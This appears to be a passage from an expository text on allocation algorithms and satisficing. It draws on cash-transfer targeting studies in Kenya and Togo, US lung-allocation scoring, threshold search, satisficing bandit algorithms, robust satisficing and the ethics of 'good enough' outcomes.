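If each extra unit helps a recipient less than the last, the program can maximise the objective by placing each unit in turn where it adds the most. Suppose one clinic would gain 10, 6 and 1 from its first three nurses, and another would gain 8, 5 and 4. With three nurses to place, the program takes the gains of 10, 8 and 6. No plan can beat this, because these are the three largest gains. Since each clinic's gains fall, the program never has to accept a small gain before it can reach a larger one.

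A similar method protects the worst-off area. In *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns*, van Lieshout (2026) assigns fire engines to stations in the Netherlands. The aim is to minimise the highest value of $\Lambda(s)/n(s)$, where $\Lambda(s)$ is the expected number of incidents around station $s$ and $n(s)$ is its number of engines. The program gives every station one engine, then adds each further engine where this ratio is highest. Van Lieshout proves that this method is optimal.

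Goods that only work in complete sets are harder to allocate. A fire engine with a crew of six gains nothing from its first five firefighters. In van Lieshout's example, two equally risky stations have two engines each and share 18 firefighters. Once each station has one full crew, a program might split the last six firefighters evenly, even though together they could staff a third engine. The objective doesn't penalise this split, because staffing a third engine would still leave the other station at the highest risk. Van Lieshout adds a tie-break rule that sends the next firefighter to the station closest to completing a crew.

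When goods differ in size, choosing the one with the highest gain per dollar can also leave part of the budget unusable. Suppose a budget of 10 can pay for one project that costs 6 and gains 9, or for two projects that cost 5 and gain 7 each. The first project gains the most per dollar, but buying it leaves 4 that the program can't use, for a total gain of 9 instead of 14. The program therefore has to compare combinations of projects, and 50 projects have about $10^{15}$ combinations. Solvers avoid checking every one by calculating an upper limit on the gain from a group of combinations and discarding the group if that limit is below the gain of the best plan found so far.

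### The neediest and the most helped in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) measured how far need and benefit diverge, using a trial by GiveDirectly, a charity Niehaus co-founded, in 653 villages in western Kenya. In villages chosen at random, the charity gave every household with a thatched roof about 1,000 dollars, three-quarters of a typical household's yearly spending, in three payments. Interviewers returned between 9 and 31 months after the payments were scheduled to start.

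The analysis covered 4,749 households in villages with and without grants. The researchers used 16 facts about each household, such as its size and livestock ownership, to predict what it would consume without a grant and how much a grant would add. They made these predictions with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and trained the model for each household only on other households. They compared the half of households predicted to be poorest per head without a grant with the half predicted to gain the most total consumption from one.

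| Yearly consumption, in dollars adjusted for local prices | Neediest half | Most-helped half |
|---|---|---|
| Per head, without a grant | 503 | 911 |
| Gain per household from the grant | 247 | 405 |

Only 26% of the neediest households were also in the most-helped half, compared with the 50% expected if need and benefit were unrelated. Household size was the best predictor of both. The neediest households had three members on average, and 36% included a widowed respondent. The most-helped had six members on average, and 12% included a widowed respondent. Every household received the same sum, so smaller households received more per person. Dividing average gains by average household size gives a gain of about 83 dollars per person for the neediest and 67 for the most-helped. If every person counts equally, total gain is the right measure for the objective, but a designer who looked only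 at gains per person would see no conflict between need and benefit.

To combine the two, the researchers used $W(y)=(1-e^{-\alpha y})/\alpha$, the same kind of exponential utility function that trading programs use. It gives a dollar for someone at consumption level $y$ a weight of $e^{-\alpha y}$. The table below shows which households the best list would include if the charity could fund half of them. Its second column applies the weights to the two groups' average consumption.

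| $\alpha$ | Weight on a dollar at 503, relative to one at 911 | Share of neediest half chosen | Share of most-helped half chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 455 | 96% | 29% |

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) concluded in the final version of their study that choosing by need alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The table supports this, since the best list comes close to the neediest half only when the weights are enormous. But a modest weight is enough to include more than half of the neediest. The 2022 draft gave the bottom figure for the neediest as 36% instead of 96%, so anyone citing the study should use the final version.

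The results are similar for the $\rho$ family. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 4 increases the share of the neediest included in the best list from 43% to 64% and reduces the share of the most-helped from 78% to 59%. For this calculation the researchers shifted all the consumption figures so that the lowest was 200 dollars, which affects the weights in the same way as adding ten did for A and B.

The evidence on who is poor is much firmer than the evidence on who benefits. The most-helped half gained 159 dollars more than the neediest half, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 268 dollars more to 31 dollars less. For assets and income, the researchers could not rule out that every household gained the same amount. The prediction method also matters greatly. Ordinary regression predicted that its most-helped half would gain 821 dollars, but that half gained 351, hardly more than the 335 gained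 by its neediest half. Choosing the households with the largest predicted gains also selects the largest errors, as happens when a trader chooses the bets that look best.

The trade-off between need and benefit may be smaller for other goods and outcomes. On an index of food security in the Kenyan trial, the neediest gained about as much as those who benefited most. In *Machine Learning and Heterogeneity in Food Aid Impacts*, Mahmoud also found only a limited trade-off in a randomised trial of food aid in Egypt, where the choice of nutritional goal mattered more.

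Ranking by benefit can also entrench disadvantage. Haushofer and colleagues warn that widows, or minorities who face discrimination, may gain less from a grant because they have fewer opportunities to use it. A program that maximises benefit would then pass over them. The researchers suggest that these households may need longer support or a different kind of help, which a program can't offer if it only chooses who gets a single grant.

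### Scoring Togo's cash scheme

The designers of Togo's rural scheme ranked people by need alone. They surveyed a sample of phone users and trained a program to predict poverty from phone records, then applied it to all subscribers in the 100 poorest districts. The records contain a lot of private information. For mobile-money payments, they include the amount and the sender's and recipient's balances (*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, 2024).

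To compare this ranking with other ways of choosing recipients, Aiken and colleagues applied the $\rho$ family to people's consumption. They assumed a budget of 4 million dollars, 154,238 registered people and equal payments to everyone chosen. Paying everybody would give each person 26 dollars, while paying 29%, the share the real scheme could afford, would give each about 89 dollars. Paying fewer people gives each a more useful sum but misses more of the poor. For each method, they calculated total welfare at every possible share and found the share that maximised it.

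When the share of people paid was set well, every method of choosing recipients gave higher welfare than paying everyone. The phone ranking gave the highest welfare in the rural scheme, but in a simulated national scheme it only matched choosing by area or by household assets. Even in the rural scheme, the phone ranking missed 53% of the poorest 29% of people. Choosing the poorest prefectures, which are large administrative areas, would have missed 61%, and choosing at random would have missed 70%.

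These results cover only people who could be in the scheme. The researchers found that the ranking did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they tested this on households with active phones. The rural results also rely on a proxy for poverty. The phone survey didn't measure consumption, so the researchers estimated it from other answers, using a formula that explained about 48% of the differences in consumption between households.

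A later trial shows why phone data is better suited to measuring need than benefit. It included 49,083 people in Togo's Savanes region in 2020 and 2021, according to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025) reports that surveys found improvements in food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic position. Phone records had successfully predicted poverty before the payments, but when the researchers used them to predict people's situation afterwards, they mostly found no statistically significant effect. Making the payments would therefore have done little to improve the score of a program rewarded for raising predicted consumption.

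*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar study in Afghanistan. A method that combined phone data with survey answers could rank a poor household as poorer than a better-off one about 78% of the time, but it again missed households without phones.

Equal payments are also a design choice. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) simulates payments in Togo that vary in size and are meant to close the gap below a poverty line. Most are smaller than a universal income supplement would be, which leaves more money for the households furthest below the line.

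### Who sets the weight

Poverty data can't determine $\rho$ or $\alpha$. One way to set them is to imagine choosing a policy without knowing which household you will belong to. Inequality then becomes a personal risk, and experiments with gambles can measure how much people dislike risk. Haushofer and colleagues cite a laboratory study in Nairobi that found an average $\alpha$ of about 0.001, at which an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing is worth 49 dollars. But people who accept a risk for themselves may still object to imposing the same outcome on a stranger. People also tend to be more cautious over small stakes than this formula can capture, so laboratory gambles may overstate the value that fits large stakes.

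Researchers can also work backwards from existing policies. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimates how much each household gains from a scheme, then finds the weights that would explain who received it. Suppose, for example, that a scheme ranks people by weight times benefit. If it scores one group 1.5 times as high as another, but the first group gains twice as much, the implied weight on the first group is 0.75 times the weight on the second.

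Björkegren and colleagues found that PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, gave priority to indigenous households, but these households gained so much more from the programme that the implied weight on their welfare was lower than for others. Inferring such weights is a useful way to check whether a policy matches its stated values. It doesn't show that the weights are right, since they may result from political bargaining or from a formula whose effects nobody examined.

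### Asking for the weights: lungs in the United States

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the US rules for sharing organs, asked people directly. Its earlier lung score, introduced in 2005, was a patient's expected days of life in the year after a transplant minus twice the expected days in a year without one. Distance was mostly a separate rule, so patients near the donor hospital generally came before sicker patients farther away.

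A composite score has ranked US lung candidates since 9 March 2023. It has the form

$$S_i=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(i)$$

where $r_k(i)$ rates patient $i$ from 0 to 1 on aim $k$, and $w_k$ is the maximum number of points for that aim. At its launch the points were as follows.

| Aim | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Urgency, from expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
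| Priority for patients under 18 | 20 |
| Rare matches: blood type, height and immune sensitivity, at 5 each | 15 |
| Priority for people who once donated an organ | 5 |
| Easier travel and delivery of the lungs | 10 |

To gather views on the weights, the network invited transplant professionals, patients, donor families and the public to compare the aims two at a time, saying which mattered more and by how much. This method, the analytic hierarchy process, turns the answers into weights. Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as access for children and four times as important as easy travel, and access for children twice as important as easy travel. The weights are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are seldom this consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best.

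Besides the average answer, the network's lung committee considered the weights implied by the old rules and simulated who would receive lungs under different sets of weights. These extra steps matter because a weight's effect depends on the range of ratings it multiplies. If most patients have similar expected survival after a transplant, 25 points for survival will change few decisions. When people are asked whether survival matters more than urgency, they can't account for this unless they know how much patients differ on each.

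Urgency measures need, but adding it to survival after a transplant makes the score roughly measure benefit. Patients get more points the shorter their predicted survival without a transplant and the longer their predicted survival with one, and the difference between the two is the benefit of the transplant. The score only approximates this difference because one prediction covers one year and the other covers five.

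The composite score also turned distance from a near-constraint into a penalty of at most 10 points, so a very sick patient far away can now outrank a less sick patient nearby. The 20 points for a child can offset most of the difference between the least and most urgent adult. The network changed the blood-type ratings in September 2023, after early results showed that patients with type O blood were receiving fewer transplants.

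## Designing an algorithm that stops at good enough

The trading and allocation programs described so far look for the highest score they can find. The term "satisficing" is used for three different designs that settle for less. One examines options in turn and takes the first that reaches a threshold. Another requires one measure to reach a set level and then optimises a different measure. The third maximises the probability of reaching a target, which can lead it to take larger risks than an ordinary maximiser would.

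### Taking the first acceptable option

The simplest design follows four steps.

1. Set a threshold and an order in which to examine the options.
2. Score the next option.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, take the option and stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.
4. If the options run out, follow a fallback rule.

Suppose a program has to sell a bond and can ask dealers for quotes one at a time. Quotes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 98 and 100 dollars. Each request costs 4 cents, because it reveals to one more dealer that somebody wants to sell. Let $V$ be the average amount the program receives, after these costs, under the best search policy. When a quote arrives, the program can take it or keep searching, which is worth $V$. It should therefore accept any quote of at least $V$, so the best policy is itself a threshold.

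At the right threshold, the cost $c$ of one more request equals the average improvement it brings:

$$c=\mathbb E[\max(x-V,0)]$$

For these quotes the right-hand side is $(100-V)^2/4$. Setting it equal to 0.04 gives $V=99.60$.

| Threshold | Average number of dealers asked | Average price accepted | Average after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any quote | 1 | 99.00 | 98.96 |
| 99.00 | 2 | 99.50 | 99.42 |
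| 99.60 | 5 | 99.80 | 99.60 |
| 99.90 | 20 | 99.95 | 99.15 |

A program that takes the first quote of 99.60 or more satisfices on price, but it also maximises price minus the cost of search. In this example, setting the threshold 20 cents too high costs as much as setting it 40 cents too low, so a designer who is unsure of the best threshold should favour a lower one.

A deadline makes the threshold fall as time runs out. If asking is free but each quote lapses before the next arrives, the program should accept whatever the last dealer quotes, which is 99.00 on average. It should therefore require at least 99.00 from the second-to-last dealer, 99.25 from the third-to-last and 99.39 from the fourth-to-last.

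The choice of an algorithm depends on computing time as well as the quality of the solution. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) compares it to a general's choice between two colonels, one who needs three days to produce a brilliant plan and one who can produce a riskier plan in three hours. If time matters enough, the faster colonel is the better choice, even though the general would prefer the slower colonel's plan if both were ready.

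They also argue that no program can guarantee the best result if its own effort counts against it. The ideal search would examine only the steps in the best solution, since any other work is wasted. But a program that examined only those steps couldn't know that its solution was the best. Their argument assumes that the program can learn what a step leads to only by examining it.

The bond calculation worked because the program had the range of quotes and the cost of requesting one. Simon's objection that choosers seldom have such information still applies, and a program without it has to learn which options are acceptable as it runs.

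### Learning which options are acceptable

A shop can discover how well a price works only by charging it. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine. A program chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and sees only the payoff of the option it picks. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total gap between the best option's average payoff and the average payoffs of the options chosen. Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls below a threshold $S$. If $r(a_t)$ is the average payoff of the option chosen at step $t$, it equals

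$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{S-r(a_t),0\}$$

Suppose a shop chooses among three prices with average payoffs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Each time the shop charges the price with the 0.6 payoff, ordinary regret rises by 0.1 and satisficing regret stays the same. The worst price adds 0.4 to ordinary regret and 0.2 to satisficing regret. Payoffs above the threshold don't reduce satisficing regret, so a very good choice on one day can't make up for a bad one on another.

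*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, an early treatment by Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), separates two design decisions. The first is whether the threshold applies to an option's average payoff or to each individual payoff. An option that pays 1 or 0.3 with equal probability averages 0.65, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 on average, but each payoff has a 50% chance of falling below that threshold. The second decision is the confidence level required to accept that an option passes. If 95% is enough, the program can stop exploring after a limited number of trials.

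If the program stops testing permanently, it will keep using a bad option forever in the remaining 5% of cases, so its expected shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the run. SELECT, a procedure from *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024), avoids this by continuing to test the option it has settled on.

1. Run an ordinary learning algorithm for a fixed number of steps, then pick at random one of the choices it made.
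2. Use that option for another fixed number of steps to collect data.
3. Keep using it for as long as a cautious estimate of its average payoff stays at or above the threshold. When the estimate falls below, start a new, longer round.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the cautious estimate after $n$ uses is

$$\text{average payoff so far}-\sqrt{\frac{4\ln n}{n}}$$

An option that has averaged 0.6 over 1,024 uses has a cautious estimate of 0.44, which is below the threshold of 0.5. After 4,096 uses with the same average, the estimate is 0.51 and the option passes.

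Feng and colleagues proved that if at least one option beats the threshold, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long the program runs. With a typical learning algorithm, the possible shortfall roughly doubles from each round to the next. But once the rounds are long enough, each has at most a one-in-four chance of ending, so the expected shortfall from later rounds shrinks by about half each time and adds up to a finite total. Ordinary regret, by contrast, must keep growing at least logarithmically with the number of steps, because the program can never be certain which option is best.

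The ceiling depends on the gap between the threshold and the best option's payoff. With a limited number of options, halving the gap roughly doubles the ceiling, so setting the threshold just below the best payoff brings little benefit. Rare runs can have very large shortfalls even when the average is low, and Feng and colleagues designed a variant, SELECT-LITE, to make such runs less likely. In a pricing simulation based on avocado sales, SELECT did better than the methods they compared it with, whether or not the threshold was attainable.

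This guarantee requires average payoffs to stay the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that it generally fails if the averages change even once at an unknown time. The best achievable satisficing regret then grows with the number of stable periods multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of steps. Roughly, a program that restarts its search after every run of bad luck will often restart needlessly, while one that waits for stronger evidence will keep using a bad option for longer. Logarithmic growth is slow, since the logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand. Regret can still stay below a constant ceiling if one option remains above the threshold throughout and no acceptable option ever becomes unacceptable.

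When stock is limited, an algorithm can have zero ordinary regret and still accumulate a large shortfall against its threshold. Suppose a shop has 500 units to sell over 1,000 periods. In each period it can sell one unit for a payoff of 1 or sell nothing for a payoff of 0. Selling in every second period earns 500, the most possible, so ordinary regret is zero. But with a threshold of 0.25 per period, each of the 500 idle periods adds a shortfall of 0.25, for a total of 125. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) uses a similar example to make this point.

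The threshold applies to the average payoff of the program's randomised choice. A shop that tosses a coin in each period to decide whether to sell therefore averages 0.5 every time and has no shortfall, even though about half its customers get nothing. A designer who cares about what each customer receives shouldn't use this measure. Random selling also uses stock unevenly. Over 1,000 tosses, the number of units sold typically varies by about 16 either side of 500, so the shop may run out early. Feng and colleagues' procedure therefore holds back a reserve that grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods.

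### Meeting a level on one measure and optimising another

A designer with two measures can set a level for one and optimise the other. The program discards every plan predicted to miss that level, then picks the remaining plan that does best on the other measure. Feng and colleagues note that retailers often set a target of 90% to 95% for the chance of having products in stock. A program can then look for the cheapest way to meet that target. The cap on variance in the Almgren-Chriss model works the same way.

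The cheapest plan usually meets the required level exactly, because any margin above it costs money. If the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, the plan will fall short about half the time. Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost also tends to select one whose cost has been underestimated, a bias that decision researchers call the optimizer's curse.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, respond by giving up some predicted performance in exchange for protection against a wrong forecast. The designer sets a target cost $\tau$, which must be at least the lowest cost achievable on past data. The program then solves

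$$\min_{x,\,k\ge 0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_P[f(x,z)]-\tau\le k\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\ \text{for every}\ P$$

Here $f(x,z)$ is the cost of plan $x$ when the uncertain quantity, such as demand, turns out to be $z$. The distribution $\hat P$ describes past data, $P$ is any distribution that might turn out to be true, and $\Delta$ measures the distance between them. This distance is zero when $P = \hat P$, so the plan must meet the target on past data. The number $k$, called fragility, limits how fast expected cost can rise above the target as $P$ moves away from $\hat P$.

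In robust optimisation, the older alternative, the designer chooses a radius $r$ instead. The program then picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost across all distributions within $r$ of the past data. Suppose a grocer has three ordering plans, with costs in thousands of dollars, and demand could differ from the forecast by any number of pallets.

| Plan | Cost if the forecast is right | Extra cost per pallet of error |
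|---|---|---|
| Lean | 100 | 8 |
| Moderate | 104 | 3 |
| Heavy | 112 | 1 |

With a target of 105, robust satisficing rules out the heavy plan and picks the moderate plan over the lean one because the moderate plan's extra cost per pallet is lower. With a target of 112, it picks the heavy plan. Robust optimisation picks the lean plan for a radius below 0.8 pallets, the moderate plan between 0.8 and 4, and the heavy plan above 4. In this case, raising the target and widening the radius produce the same sequence of plans.

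Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) proved in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* that versions of the two methods match in this way when the uncertainty affects only the objective and some standard mathematical conditions hold. But *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) contains counterexamples, and adding a fourth plan to the grocer's problem, at a cost of 109 plus 2.5 per pallet, creates another. With a target of 110, robust satisficing picks this plan, yet robust optimisation never does, because at every radius some other plan has a lower worst-case cost. The two methods match again if the grocer can split an order between plans. Ordering half under the moderate plan and half under the heavy one costs 108 plus 2 per pallet, which is less than the fourth plan costs at every level of error.

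Long and colleagues tested their method on choosing investments and on deciding how much stock to hold and move around a network. It outperformed robust optimisation on several measures when tested on data the program hadn't used. Sim et al. (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, found the largest gains over other methods when data were scarce. Melvyn Sim helped develop the method and co-wrote both studies, so tests by other groups would be useful.

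When both methods can reach the same plans, one can outperform the other only if its parameter is set better. A manager can say that a cost 5% above the best estimate is acceptable, but few could choose a radius, which limits how far apart two probability distributions may be. The radius is usually chosen by trying several values on data held back from the program. This works poorly for a firm with a year of weekly records, because it has only 52 observations to divide up.

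Zhao and colleagues also use a forecasting program's past errors to convert a target into the probability of meeting it, or a desired probability into a target. If nine in ten past errors were no larger than two pallets, the grocer's moderate plan should cost at most 110 about nine times in ten, as long as future errors resemble past ones. In tests on a standard selection problem, their approach outperformed two robust methods that rely on grouping past cases by between 23% and 98%. It also cut costs and improved reliability in an online-grocery study. They found that a good forecast mattered most, and that adding a second model to predict the size of the errors sometimes worsened the results.

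### Maximising the chance of reaching a target

Both methods for the grocer take account of how far costs rise. A program can instead count only whether it reaches the target. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average score is the probability of success. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to connect satisficing with ordinary game theory. This design is therefore a maximiser whose utility function has a single step.

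Suppose a fund holds 90 million dollars and needs 100 million. It can stake any amount it has on even-money bets that it wins 45% of the time. Every bet loses 10% of the stake on average, so a program that maximises average wealth doesn't bet, and neither does a Kelly investor. But the fund can't reach 100 million without betting.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed in 1965 that the best way to reach a target at unfavourable odds is to bet boldly. The fund stakes just enough to reach the target in one win, or everything it has if that isn't enough. It starts by staking 10. If it loses, it has 80 and stakes 20, and after another loss it has 60 and stakes 40. A third loss leaves 20, which it must double twice to get back to 80. With $Q(w)$ for the chance of success from wealth $w$, the rule gives

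$$\begin{aligned}Q(90)&=0.45+0.55\,Q(80)\\ Q(80)&=0.45+0.55\,Q(60)\\ Q(60)&=0.45+0.55\,Q(20)\\ Q(20)&=0.45^2\,Q(80)\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $Q(80)=0.743$ and $Q(90)=0.859$. The fund reaches its target about 86% of the time and loses everything the other 14%, so its average final wealth is about 86.

Small bets do far worse, although they look more cautious. A fund that stakes 1 at a time until it reaches 100 or runs out succeeds only 13% of the time. On average, it stakes about 770 in total, compared with 41 under bold betting, and loses a tenth of what it stakes.

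| Objective | Best plan | Chance of reaching 100 | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise average wealth | Don't bet | 0% | 90 |
| Maximise the chance of reaching 100 | Bet boldly | 86% | 86 |
| The same, but never fall below 80 | Stake 10 once | 45% | 89 |

Whether the bold plan makes sense depends on what happens if the fund finishes below 100. If the fund must repay a debt of 100 or shut down, falling to zero may be little worse than staying at 90. If 100 is only the level at which a manager earns a bonus, the investors bear a 14% risk of ruin for a target that doesn't matter to them. The designer can limit the loss by setting a floor, such as 80. The designer can also have the program minimise the average shortfall, in which case it won't bet, because the average shortfall is 10 without betting and about 14 under the bold plan.

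At the target, the same objective produces extreme caution. On the last day, a fund with exactly 100 would not stake even one dollar on a bet with a 99% chance of winning. A fund with 105 would gain nothing by protecting the extra 5. Some animals show a similar switch between risk and caution. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) cites studies in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when they expected too little food to meet their needs, and reliable sources when they expected enough.

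### Counting people over a line

Counting how many people reach a line has the same effect when a program distributes money. Suppose four people have incomes of 9, 8, 7 and 2, the poverty line is 10, and the budget is 6. They need 1, 2, 3 and 8 to reach the line. A program that maximises the number of people who reach the line spends the entire budget on the three closest to it and gives the poorest person nothing.

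A program that minimises the sum of squared gaps starts with the largest gap, because reducing it lowers the sum fastest. It gives the poorest person 5, which brings their income to 7, the same as the next poorest person's. It then splits the remaining 1 equally between these two. The poorest person receives 5.5 in total, and nobody crosses the line.

| | Incomes | People below the line | Total gap | Sum of squared gaps |
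|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any payments | 9, 8, 7, 2 | 4 | 14 | 78 |
| Maximise people lifted over | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Minimise squared gaps | 9, 8, 7.5, 7.5 | 4 | 8 | 17.5 |

The total gap is the same under both plans, so a program minimising it could choose either. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke put all three measures into one formula in 1984. For a line $z$ and incomes $y_i$, they raise each poor person's gap, as a share of the line, to a power $\alpha$ and add up the results:

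$$\sum_{y_i<z}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With a power of 0, the formula counts the people below the line. With a power of 1 it adds up their gaps, and with a power of 2 it adds up the squared gaps. Higher powers give more weight to the poorest, much as a higher $\rho$ does in a welfare function. Unlike a welfare function, the formula gives no weight to changes above the line.

A program judged by the number of people over the line can even score better by taking money from the poorest. With a budget of 5 instead of 6, it could lift only two people over the line. If it could also collect money, taking 1 from the person with an income of 2 would let it lift a third. A designer who must report this count should at least add a constraint that nobody loses money, and publish the squared gaps alongside the count.

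Schools have faced a similar incentive. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that took effect in 2002, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied the effects in Chicago of this law and a similar local reform from 1996. Reading and maths scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. Their results also suggested that when the pass mark moved, teachers shifted their attention to the pupils near the new one. Jennifer Booher-Jennings had earlier described teachers in Texas concentrating on "bubble kids", the pupils just below the pass mark.

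The pattern isn't universal. Matthew Springer's 2008 study of another US state found gains for low-scoring pupils in schools at risk of failing, without losses for high-scoring ones. Teachers have motives besides the official score, and these may protect some pupils. A program that allocates tutoring hours solely to raise the pass rate offers no such protection. If the program were scored on each pupil's progress, helping pupils far from the pass mark would raise its score, provided that the test can measure progress at their level.

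### Setting, testing and revising the threshold

A threshold can come from outside the program, such as the amount of a debt that falls due or the cost of an adequate diet, or from a calculation, as with the 99.60 for the bond. Long and colleagues suggest setting a cost target as a multiple of the lowest cost on past data, for example 1.05. That lowest cost is usually too optimistic, so the program probably can't meet a target set with a multiple very close to 1.

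Business goals can also serve as thresholds. Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021), in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, argue that a goal set by the user can shorten the search when trials are scarce, as with visitors to a website or patients in a clinical trial. In their experiments, their method explored less and ran faster than standard ones, but its performance depended on the threshold they set.

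Random error can make an option appear to pass a threshold that it falls short of. Suppose a program examines ten options that all have a true value of 0.45, against a threshold of 0.5. If each estimate has a typical error of 0.05, the chance that at least one option appears to pass is 82%, so a program that takes the first apparent pass will usually accept an option that falls short. Requiring the estimate to exceed the threshold by two typical errors cuts that chance to about 1%, but then an option with a true value of 0.6 passes only half the time. More data on each option reduces both kinds of mistake.

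A designer can test a threshold by running the program at several settings on data it hasn't seen. The share of options that pass shows whether the threshold narrows the choice. The test should also record the average and worst shortfalls, because the pass rate alone would have made the bold fund and the poverty count look successful.

In Wall's simulated organisations, adjusting the threshold during the search, as Simon suggested, sometimes made it swing up and down. When managers' decisions depended heavily on each other, the threshold could fall below zero, so that managers accepted changes that made performance worse. They also searched so intensely that it could destabilise the organisation. Updating the threshold less often and limiting how far it can move each time should reduce these swings.

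Whether to lower a threshold depends on where it came from. If asking dealers becomes more expensive, the program should accept a lower price for the bond. But if a cash scheme can't lift anybody to the poverty line, lowering the line improves the scheme's score without helping anyone eat better.

### When no option passes, or many do

Shinriki and colleagues studied a simple rule for bandits that shows what an impossible threshold does. The rule scores each option by the share of trials it has received, multiplied by the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the threshold:

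$$I_i=\frac{n_i}{N}(\bar r_i-S)$$

The program picks the option with the highest score. If some options pass, it favours those with a long record. If none passes, all the scores are negative and it favours options it has hardly tried. Trying these helps it find an acceptable option if one exists, but if none does, it keeps exploring forever.

They ran 1,000 simulations with eight options and set the threshold at 1, the highest payoff possible. The program's regret kept growing in proportion to time. A version that lowered the threshold as evidence came in did much better. For each rival $j$ of the leading option $g$, it calculates

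$$S_j=\bar r_g+\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}(\bar r_g-\bar r_j)$$

where $q_j$ shrinks towards zero as evidence builds up that the rival is worse. The new threshold is the highest $S_j$, or the original threshold if that is lower. If the leader averages 0.7 and its only rival averages 0.5, the threshold is about 0.84 after ten trials of the rival and only just above 0.70 after a hundred. The program therefore explores while a rival might still be better, then settles on the leader. Shinriki and colleagues haven't proved that this adjustment is the best one, and they tested it only with payoffs of 0 or 1 and unchanging odds.

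When no option is good enough, SELECT instead keeps starting new rounds, and its ordinary regret grows about as slowly as that of the learning algorithm it contains. A program that must meet a level on one measure before optimising another needs an explicit fallback for when it can't reach that level. Otherwise, a solver will report that no solution exists and return no plan. The designer could have the program minimise the shortfall or pass the case to a person.

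A program that stops searching once it is satisfied can leave another program without an acceptable option. Suppose one delivery van can use either a fast or a slow charger, while a second van needs the fast one to finish its round. If the first van takes the fast charger and stops searching, the second has no acceptable option. White and colleagues describe this kind of deadlock in methods where satisfied programs never change their choice. Their own method allows satisfied programs to move, and in their simulations it almost always reached a stable result. In a stable result, no unsatisfied program can become satisfied by changing only its own choice, though some programs may remain unsatisfied.

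When many options pass, the rule for choosing among them matters more than the threshold. Taking the first one found is quick, but it makes the result depend on the order of the search. If the options have a natural order, the program can look for the lowest one that passes. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) studies this problem. A shop could use this approach to find the smallest discount that meets its sales target. A second measure can also decide among the options that pass, as cost does for the retailers. When a program distributes scarce goods, the order of the search can decide who benefits. If 500 applicants qualify for 100 grants and the program reads the list alphabetically, the grants go to people whose surnames come early in the alphabet. A lottery would give each qualified applicant a one-in-five chance.

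## Deciding whether less than the best is acceptable

A program that stops at its threshold may pass over a better option. A designer who judges actions by their outcomes has to defend this, because by that standard the program has done worse than it could. Moral philosophers have argued since 1984 about whether such a defence exists. Most of their arguments are about people but also apply to programs. The main exception is the argument that morality requires only a limited amount of effort or sacrifice from a person.

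### Two meanings of "good enough"

Maximising consequentialism holds that an act is right only if no available act has a better outcome. This is very demanding. Slater points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that it makes going to the cinema or buying a spare pair of shoes wrong if the time or money could do more good elsewhere. Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism in 1984 to bring the theory closer to ordinary moral judgement. On this view, an act can be right because its outcome is good enough, even if the agent could have done better. One of Slote's examples is a person who has had a good lunch and would still enjoy a free chocolate bar, but doesn't bother to get one.

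Philip Pettit replied to Slote the same year. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum summarises Pettit's rule as, roughly, taking the first option above a threshold. That suits someone who meets options one at a time. But Pettit also held that a better option always gives the chooser some reason to take it, so someone who can see a better and a worse option needs a reason to take the worse one.

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka separates two meanings of "good enough". An outcome can reach an absolute level, or it can come reasonably close to the best one available. For example, if well-being runs from 0 to 100, the absolute rule could require a level of 60, and the comparative rule could require 80% of the largest possible improvement.

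| Situation now | Best reachable | Absolute rule requires | Comparative rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 68 |
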